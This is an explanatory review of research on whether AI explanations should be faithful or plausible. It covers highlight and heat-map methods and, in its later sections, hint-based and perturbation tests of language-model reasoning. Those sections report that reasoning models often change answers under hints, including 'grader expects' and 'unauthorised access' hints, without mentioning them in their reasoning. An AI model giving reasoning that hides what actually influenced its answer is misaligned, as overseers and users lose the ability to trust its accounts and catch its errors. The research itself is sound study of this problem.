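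None of these researchers tested whether people read highlights as summaries or as evidence, or whether predict-select-verify prevents misunderstandings. They could test this with counterfactual simulation, by showing people the Iran review with "disappointed" highlighted and asking them to predict the model's output for the Hawaii version. People who take the highlight as a complete summary should expect the same output, because "Iran" isn't highlighted, while people who take it as one piece of evidence have no particular reason to expect that.

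## Should an explanation aim to be plausible?

Some highlights from select-predict models look absurd, such as a single full stop. One possible response is to require highlights that people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg strongly oppose this, and in their 2021 paper they call pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. Other researchers defend plausibility as a goal for teaching, justifying decisions or training better models. Some of these positions are compatible because the researchers don't all mean the same thing by "plausibility".

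### Clarity, agreement and persuasion

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists plausibility among the properties an explanation should have and defines it as agreement with human expectations. According to the review, plausibility is desirable because people will accept such explanations more readily and find them easier to interpret. Under the same heading, the review discusses clarity, the property of being unambiguous.

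These are different aims. Suppose a developer wants a more plausible explanation of the Iran classifier, which calls a film review negative because of the word "Iran":

- To make the form comprehensible, the developer replaces the highlight with the sentence "The program output 'negative' because the review contains the word 'Iran'." This is easier to understand, but the reason is just as silly.
- To get agreement with human reasons, the developer makes the explanation show "disappointed", either by changing the explanation method or by retraining the classifier to rely on that word.
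- To persuade, the developer chooses whichever explanation makes the most users accept the label "negative".

### The ethical objection

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. Drawing on research into human explanation, they say an explanation can help someone predict what will happen, check or correct the explainer's understanding, assign blame, or justify a decision and persuade others to accept it. They say that users of an AI system want to understand how it reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. If developers optimise explanations for plausibility, the explainer's goal therefore differs from the user's.

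Whether an explanation aims to be plausible matters most when the model is wrong. A faithful explanation lets the user discover the mistake, while one designed to convince makes the mistake seem correct. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the second kind to an intentional lie. The comparison doesn't require the program to have intentions, because developers choose what to optimise.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies directly to persuasion. It also applies to agreement with human reasons if the developer changes the explanation but not the model. It doesn't apply to comprehensible form, since they want users to understand the model's steps so that users can judge for themselves whether the steps are plausible.

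### Does agreement help people understand?

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) go further and argue against optimising for plausibility even when explanations are faithful. They mostly use "plausibility" to mean agreement with human reasons, which researchers measure by comparing an explanation with the words or image regions that people mark.

One of their examples is a heat-map that highlights part of a brain scan to explain why a model output "high-grade tumour". To follow the explanation, a doctor has to infer that the region shows a feature called tumour enhancement and that this feature indicates a high-grade tumour. Doctors do this automatically when they would have chosen the same region, but they can't do it when the heat-map highlights healthy tissue. In an earlier study by the same researchers, doctors preferred heat-maps that missed important regions to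 ones that included irrelevant regions, because the irrelevant regions confused them.

Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations should supply the missing steps. In a later version of the paper, they imagine a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies by relying on the flower in the picture. A heat map highlighting the flower puzzles people if it has no caption. If a caption says what the highlighted region shows, they understand how the classifier reached its output, even though a flower is a bad reason to call an insect a bee.

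*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) takes the opposite view, that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. The bee classifier is a good counterexample if "plausible" means agreeing with human reasons. The claim is more reasonable if "plausible" means only that people can understand the explanation, but then it supports putting explanations in a comprehensible form rather than making them agree with human reasons.

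### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

Jin and colleagues also argue that plausible explanations can stop people from noticing a model's errors. They prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person helped by the model can't be more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone.

Their setup is simple. A doctor either accepts the model's output or ignores it and decides alone, and the chance of accepting depends on how plausible the explanation is. Suppose the model is right on a share *A* of cases, and the doctor alone is right on a share *H*, whether or not the model is right. If the doctor accepts a share *r* of the model's right outputs and *w* of its wrong ones, their accuracy with the model's help is

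*A* · *r* + *H* · [*A*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *w*)]

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a doctor is right 70% of the time when working alone or after rejecting the model's output. If explanations look better when the model is right, so that the doctor accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, the doctor's accuracy with the model is 87.4%. If the doctor accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, accuracy is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so it can't exceed 80%. A developer who makes every explanation so convincing that the doctor accepts every output therefore reduces accuracy from 87.4% to 80%.

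The proof assumes that the doctor's decision to accept the model's output is unrelated to their own confidence. A doctor who relied on the model only when unsure could do better than 80% even with uninformative explanations. In the best case, they would use it for exactly the 30 cases out of 100 they would otherwise get wrong. If the model was right on 24 of those, they would get 94 right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real users may combine their own judgement with the model's in more complicated ways. Their practical point still holds, because an explanation that looks good whatever the output gives no warning of an error.

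Jin and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from medical imaging. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours, then saw a model's output and a heat-map before making a final decision. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heat-map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. This fits the idea that plausible explanations make people accept outputs, but a doctor who already agreed with the model would probably also rate its heat-map higher. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was and still found an effect, but they call the evidence indirect. Since the doctors had recorded an initial decision, looking only at cases where they first disagreed with the model would be more informative.

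The other evidence comes from 16 explanation methods applied to brain-tumour classifiers. Methods whose heat-maps fell more within the tumour on average also produced a larger share of "misleading" explanations, which Jin and colleagues define as plausible explanations of wrong outputs. This result is almost guaranteed, because a method that highlights the tumour more often across all scans will also do so on the misclassified ones, unless its plausibility depends on whether the output is right.

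The ethical objection concerns explanations that misdescribe the model, while Jin and colleagues' argument also covers accurate ones. The two therefore apply to different things a developer might do:

| What the developer does | Could the explanation misdescribe the model? | Could it make a wrong output more convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the same reason more clearly | no, if the wording is accurate | yes, if the reason sounds good |
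| Changes the explanation to show human reasons | yes | yes |
| Retrains the model to use human reasons | only if the explanation method is unfaithful | yes, when the model is still wrong |
| Chooses whatever persuades users | yes | yes |

### Do experts notice implausible explanations?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use explanation tools. They gave 11 of them a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, along with charts of how each feature affected its output. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and tasks, such as an altered age of 38 for 10% of the high earners, which made the charts spike at that age.

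On average, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant wrote about it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features with the smallest effects appeared to matter most. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but there was no significant difference in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience gave lower ratings.

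This is good evidence that experts can trust explanations too much, but not that plausibility was the main cause. Some participants said they trusted the tools because they were popular or because the charts looked transparent. Others invented a reason for whatever the chart showed, including one who said that a rearranged chart made "actual sense". An odd explanation is therefore a less reliable warning than the ethical objection suggests, since readers may make it plausible themselves. (The study used tables of data, and people might react differently to highlighted text.)

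*Sensible AI* (2022) offers a reason for this behaviour, based on the work of Karl Weick, who studied how people make sense of events. Weick thought people usually prefer a good story to an accurate one. If a heat-map suggests a plausible story about a scan, a radiologist may not look for a more accurate one, even if the model relies on a misleading pattern. Other experiments have found that misleading explanations can increase people's trust in a flawed model.

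### When the model has good reasons

The ethical objection is weakest when a model reasons much as people do. Once developers retrain the Iran classifier to rely on "disappointed", highlighting that word is both faithful and plausible, although the label is still wrong. The highlight accurately shows what Jacovi and Goldberg would call an innocent mistake.

By Jin and colleagues' definition, this highlight is misleading because it is a plausible explanation of a wrong output. "Misleading" is an odd word for an accurate explanation, but the danger is real because a user may accept the wrong label. The developer can't make the explanation less plausible without also making it less faithful, so it would be better to follow two of Jin and colleagues' suggestions by telling users how often plausible explanations accompany wrong outputs and showing them the second most likely output with its own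 explanation. A user who saw "Interesting" given as a reason for "positive" and "disappointed" as a reason for "negative" might reread the review.

When a model uses the reasons people would give, a faithful method will produce plausible explanations anyway, so optimising it for agreement with people makes little difference. This optimisation makes the most difference, and does the most harm, when the model's reasons differ from the ones people would give. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the related point that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so agreement with that knowledge is not useful evidence about the model's mechanism.

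Plausibility could still help to choose between equally faithful explanations. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) quotes an earlier paper's view that, when explanation methods are equally correct, the one that agrees more with people may be preferable. This is harmless if the explanations state the same reason in different ways, but it can hide a reason if they give different ones. For example, a classifier might call a review negative because of both "Iran" and "disappointed", when either word would have been enough. A rule that always showed the more sensible word would hide the use of "Iran", although each highlight would be partly right.

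*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods on several language tasks and suggests that developers could optimise them to be both faithful and plausible. However, the study measured plausibility as agreement with explanations written by GPT-4, and people might have chosen different words.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

*Exploring the Trade-off* also answers Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection directly. It trains the classifier on human rationales so that the classifier makes its decisions for better reasons. It leaves the explanation method unchanged rather than adjusting it to convince users.

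Jin and colleagues agree that when the explanation method is fixed, optimising for plausibility changes what the model learns and may reduce its errors. They object only to crediting the explanation method with the improvement. They also warn that forcing a model to use human reasons can reduce accuracy, because models and people learn differently. *Exploring the Trade-off* expects such a loss and looks for a balance between accuracy and plausibility.

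This seems the best defence of agreement with human reasons as an aim, but it depends on the training having the intended effect. The developer wants the classifier to stop relying on "Iran", but the training rewards it for an explanation that highlights "disappointed". If the explanation is a set of attention weights, the classifier could put most of its weight on "disappointed" and still rely on "Iran". Zhong and colleagues' results on news text show that this worry is realistic, because rationale-trained attention was convincing but a poor guide to the most influential word. A developer should therefore check the classifier without relying on its explanations, for example by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" and seeing whether the output still changes.

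Training the component that produces the explanation is harder to defend. *UNIREX* (2021) describes how to train the component that chooses which words to highlight on human rationales. It acknowledges that annotators mark reasons for the correct label, which may not be the label the model outputs, but argues that this isn't a significant problem if the component and the classifier are trained together. In the Iran review, whose correct label is "positive", annotators would probably mark "Interesting". If the classifier still output "negative", the component would be learning to give a reason for the opposite label.

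### Explanations that teach or justify

Wiegreffe and Pinter allow an explanation to give only plausible reasons for an output. By that standard, work on plausible rationales is worthwhile even if the rationales are unfaithful. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter when discussing a model that assigns medical codes to hospital discharge summaries and highlights a short passage for each code. Someone checking the codes could use these passages to find evidence in the summary, even if the model had relied on something else.

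Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example from teaching in which a student asks a language model for the value of 5! (five factorial). The model may have memorised the answer or computed it in a way no person would. The explanation 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help the student, but a faithful description of what the model did wouldn't.

A calculation that shows a student why 5! is 120 is a good explanation because it is correct and easy to follow. A convincing but wrong calculation would harm the student, so the example isn't really an argument for plausibility. The calculation also explains the mathematical result, not why the model output 120, so it conflicts with faithfulness only if someone presents it as an account of what the model did.

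*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit more from explanations that fit their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. It reports that its users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm worked, but acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being true, faithful to the model, or valid in the field. An explanation used for teaching must at least be true, which plausibility doesn't guarantee. Users who don't ask how an algorithm works may still assume that the explanation they receive describes it.

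A justification can be useful if the user can check it. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and gives an explanation citing the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The prediction was actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit. A doctor could look up the blood results and decide whether they support the prediction. But the results wouldn't show that the model hadn't used them, so they would be no reason to trust its *next* prediction.

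It makes sense to penalise implausible evidence in justifications. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a set of criteria for rating explanations, lets evaluators mark a justification as bad if they find its evidence implausible. The paper notes the concern that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception, and says the criteria aren't meant to assess whether explanations are true.

### Choosing by use

Because these purposes differ, Agarwal and colleagues propose that developers choose between faithfulness and plausibility according to the application. They argue that healthcare, finance and law need highly faithful explanations, even if these are less plausible. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a model's output needs to know whether the model used medically sensible features. Agarwal and colleagues prioritize plausibility for education, storytelling and other creative uses.

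However, the field of application is only a rough guide. A student who wants to know why a program gave her essay a low mark is using an educational tool, but she needs to know what lowered the mark. A medical student who asks how a disease causes a symptom is asking about medicine, so a description of the model's computation wouldn't help. Choosing a standard according to the user's question would be more precise. Developers would then need to label explanations clearly, because a user who asks about the subject may mistake the answer for a description of the model.

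*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers it desirable for an explanation to be both faithful and plausible, but warns that a plausible, unfaithful one may deceive users. Developers can prioritize faithfulness by first establishing what the model relied on and then choosing how to present it, much as Herman proposed in 2017. The presentation can use shorter sentences, familiar words and captions for highlighted regions, but it can't replace a word the model relied on, such as "Iran", with a more plausible one, such as "disappointed".

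Jin and colleagues add another condition, that plausibility should be a means of helping users, so they would measure whether an explanation's plausibility correlates with the correctness of the output. For the 16 methods they tested on brain tumours, they report correlations of only around 0.3 to 0.4. They compare a good explanation to a statistical test, which scientists don't design to favour the hypothesis they hope is true.

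Developers shouldn't optimise the correlation between plausible explanations and correct outputs on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-map, which shades content words when the output is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would score extremely well without describing the model at all. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by treating faithfulness as a minimum requirement. But a faithful explanation of a mistake made for sensible reasons will still look plausible, so the correlation can rise only so far before some explanations become less faithful.

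## Do the two standards carry over to explanations written by language models?

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. A model outputs a label, and a separate generator, trained on explanations written by people, produces a sentence to explain it. Training rewards the generator for writing what a person would have written, but not for describing the model. Both definitions still apply to large language models, which now write explanations of their own answers. These explanations are harder to test than highlights, and another language model often judges them.

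### Fluent reasons for any answer

In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf studied e-UG, a generator of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. One component of e-UG answers questions about pictures, and another explains the answers. The explaining component receives the question and the answer directly, so it could write a sensible explanation without using anything from the component that found the answer. When Ambsdorf removed these inputs, the answer and the explanation depended on more similar words on one dataset. There was no such improvement for the pictures, or on a second dataset.

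A single large language model produces both the answer and the explanation, one word or word fragment at a time, based on all the text so far. Agarwal and colleagues say these explanations are so plausible mainly because the models learn from huge amounts of human writing and developers then adjust them using people's feedback on their outputs. People giving that feedback can't see how a model reached its answer, so they can rate a false but convincing explanation as highly as a true one.

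Agarwal and colleagues include an example in which a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It said yes, because throw-ins are common in football. With the two answer options swapped, it said no, because midfielders like Silva don't typically take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

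Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that explanations written by language models come from introspection, because a model writes them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues' experiment with substitute explanations suggests that models may have some privileged access to their own workings, but this access accounted for only a small part of what observers gained.

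### Before or after the answer

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the answer and can only be an accurate or inaccurate report of how the model reached it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it produces the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can be part of the process that people want explained.

The reasoning a language model writes isn't necessarily faithful. The model might have given the same answer without it, or the reasoning might leave out whatever led the model to that answer. Asking for reasoning can also change the answer, in which case the reasoning explains a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

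Reasoning models produce both kinds of text. Developers train them to write long reasoning first and then a final answer for the user, which may include a short explanation.

### Adding a hint

A common test adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

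1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young used two judges. One was the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The other was a procedure that first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The table shows how often each judge counted the reasoning as faithful:

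| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
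| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

The rate depends as much on the judge as on the hint. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate with one judge and the highest with the other, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to check whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the word search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

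Young also assumes the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer, but almost any change to a question can change some answers. A sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint would have happened anyway, and the reasoning in those cases rightly didn't mention the hint, then the reasoning mentioned it in about 50% of the remaining cases, compared with 35.5% of all 650.

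Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for written reasoning in 2023 and found that suggested answers and other cues influenced models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, another group led by Chen (in a different paper from the one on counterfactual simulation) applied it to reasoning models and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young used the same six types of hint but got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model explain the gap. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

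The hints in Young's study were also all misleading. He cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overestimate how faithful reasoning is when the hint is right.

Models mention hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. Young found the same pattern, and describes it as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that some final texts contain hardly any explanation, because his prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. An answer of just "B" isn't an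 unfaithful explanation, but someone who reads only the final text still won't learn about the hint.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can omit a hint because it is incomplete rather than false, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network. On three small language models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results.

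They also sampled each model's output 128 times per question to see whether it would mention the hint eventually. Their measure is the chance of getting at least one output that mentions the hint in *k* attempts:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. One model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 with the professor hint, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were tags or visual markers.

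Zaman and Srivastava argue that more samples wouldn't help if the omissions reflected real unfaithfulness, but more samples would raise the score even for a model that usually omits the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its outputs, it would still have a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. People usually read one output, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. The high score therefore shows only that the model can mention the hint.

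The distinction between false and incomplete explanations is still useful, since an explanation can be accurate but leave something out. But an explanation that omits the hint leaves out the reason the model gave one answer rather than another, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. Such reasoning helps cause the answer, but a reader can't tell what influenced the reasoning. A select-predict model has the same problem when it selects "disappointed" because the review mentions Iran.

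### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested written reasoning by changing it instead of the question. Suppose a model has to work out how many people are on a tram after 15 of its 40 passengers get off and 8 get on. It writes "40 − 15 = 25, and 25 + 8 = 33", then answers 33. There are four tests:

- **Early answering.** Researchers cut the reasoning off after "25" and ask for the answer.
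- **Adding mistakes.** They use a language model to change "25" to "35", and the model under test continues from there.
- **Filler.** They replace all the reasoning with dots.
- **Paraphrasing.** They reword the start of the reasoning and let the model continue.

In the first three tests, the answer should change if the model relied on what it wrote. For example, with the mistake, the answer should be 43. In the paraphrasing test, the answer should stay the same because the meaning hasn't changed.

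The tests' verdicts are debatable. A model that detected the mistake and still answered 33 would count as unfaithful, although ignoring an error is sensible. A model that answers 33 after the cut may be able to add 8 to 25 without writing it down. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that written reasoning only marginally improved the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' models, so the tests can't distinguish a model that doesn't use its reasoning from one that didn't need it.

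If replacing a model's written reasoning with dots changes its answer, the answer depended on that text, but not necessarily for the reasons the text gives. Zaman and Srivastava found many cases in which this replacement changed the answer although the reasoning never mentioned the hint in the prompt. Filler tests count such reasoning as faithful because the answer depends on it, while hint tests count it as unfaithful because it omits the hint.

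### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection to all these tests is that they measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, and reveal nothing about its internal processes. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model's answers and explanations could agree even if different internal mechanisms produced them.

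To compare the tests, they ran them on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of written reasoning that each test counted as faithful for three of the models on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs:

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 |
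| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The problem is clearest with GPT-2, whose answers hardly ever change, however researchers alter the text. It therefore gets a perfect score on tests that reward a stable answer and zero on tests that reward a changed one, and researchers learn nothing about its explanations from either score.

These models could barely do the task, though. With written reasoning, they got 32%, 38% and 37% of the labels right, compared with 33% for guessing. The tests might agree better on models that actually reason about the task.

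Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't alter the input. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates how similar the two sets of contributions are. A score of 1 means that the words contributed in the same proportions to both. Parcalabescu and Frank say CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings but still measures self-consistency.

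Another weakness of CC-SHAP is that it doesn't account for the explanation's content. Suppose the word "Iran" in a review is the main influence on both a model's answer, "negative", and its explanation, "The reviewer is disappointed by the length". The score would be high even though the explanation doesn't mention Iran.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* partly answers the objection by using self-consistency to test specific claims. If a model lists the words that were important for its prediction, it shouldn't be able to make that prediction without them. If it can, the claim is wrong, and researchers can tell without looking inside the model. Passing such a test proves much less. The results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. For sentiment classification, the most faithful explanations were edited texts meant to change the label for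 Llama 2, and lists of important words for Mistral.

### Comparing internal causes

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, responded to the objection by measuring what happens inside the model. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. In one of their examples, a model has to decide whether girls in a room with blue curtains could be in a room with red curtains. The method works like this:

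1. The researchers run the model on the original text and record its internal state for every word at every layer.
2. They change "blue" to "red", which reverses the correct answer, and run the model again.
3. They repeat the altered run with one recorded state copied back in, and measure how much the probability of the original output recovers.

If the original answer has a probability of 0.1 in the altered run and 0.6 after Yeo and colleagues restore one state, that state has an effect of 0.5. They repeat this at each layer for every word from the altered word onwards, producing one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. Their faithfulness score, Causal Faithfulness, is the similarity between the two grids and ranges from −1 to 1.

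Causal Faithfulness doesn't feed the model meaningless fragments, as computing Shapley values can. But on e-SNLI the researchers used human rationales to choose which words to alter, so the test covers the words that people consider important. It also shares CC-SHAP's weakness, because two similar grids don't show that the explanation's content is true. The two measures can disagree sharply. On ComVE, a task about spotting statements that defy common sense, the smallest model scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness.

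### Are more plausible explanations more faithful?

Yeo and colleagues compared Causal Faithfulness with plausibility for six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model: three sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions. They found a positive correlation on e-SNLI and a stronger one on ComVE, but urged caution because the sample was small.

GPT-4o, another language model, produced the plausibility scores by rating each explanation on six statements, including that the explanation of how the AI model works "is accurate". GPT-4o had no information about how the Gemma models worked, so it could only judge whether the explanation sounded right. It also received human-written explanations of the correct answer for reference, which probably lowered its ratings when a model explained a wrong answer.

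The more accurate models also had higher faithfulness scores. Across the six models, Yeo and colleagues' figures for accuracy and Causal Faithfulness correlate at about 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE. Better models may do better at everything, including writing explanations that GPT-4o rates highly. A correlation across models doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the *same* model is more likely to be faithful. Chen and colleagues' study of counterfactual simulation came closer to making that comparison and found almost no correlation.

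In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their predictions by editing the input so that the prediction would change. For the Iran classifier, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would be a successful edit. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, and their edits were closer to human rationales. Again, this doesn't show that success and closeness to human rationales are evidence of each other, only that both improved with size.

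It is unclear whether explanations always improve with model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from the Qwen 3 models became steadily more useful for prediction as the models got larger, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models.

### Which guidelines still hold?

The guideline to name the property being evaluated matters even more for explanations written by language models, because "faithfulness" can mean that the explanation mentions a hint, that the answer depends on the written reasoning, or that the answer and the explanation have similar internal causes. The warning about inherently interpretable models applies directly to reasoning models, since readable reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. User performance is no better evidence of faithfulness for these explanations than it was for heat-maps.

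Hint tests fit the guideline on gold labels well. Young notes that around 6.7% of the labels in one of his two question sets are wrong, but that this doesn't affect the faithfulness rates, because they depend on whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that researchers can't obtain correct explanations for models to learn from needs some qualification. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on substitutes, which were one-word explanations produced by an attribution method. Their explanations generally became more faithful, including on other classification tasks and in other explanation styles. But the quality of the substitutes depends on the attribution method, and the study mostly covers explanations that involve a single word.

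Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline against using human judgements of quality to evaluate faithfulness should also cover judgements by language models. Their reason was that people don't know how the model being explained works. Using GPT-4o to judge an explanation by Gemma is cheaper than using a person, but GPT-4o lacks that information too.

A language model can check whether thousands of texts mention a hint, and researchers can compare its verdicts with their own, because the evidence is in the text. Zaman and Srivastava made this comparison and found 80% agreement. That leaves enough errors to affect a comparison between models, especially if the judging model makes more of them on one model's style of writing. Young reports that for hints about an expert's opinion, agreement between automatic judges was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance.

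Plausibility depends on what people think of an explanation, so a language model's rating is only a prediction of their judgment. Yeo and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by citing an earlier study in which human and model preferences correlated strongly. That is reasonable support if the explanations and audience are similar to those in that study, but a rating from GPT-4o can't establish that a doctor or a defence lawyer would find the same explanation convincing.
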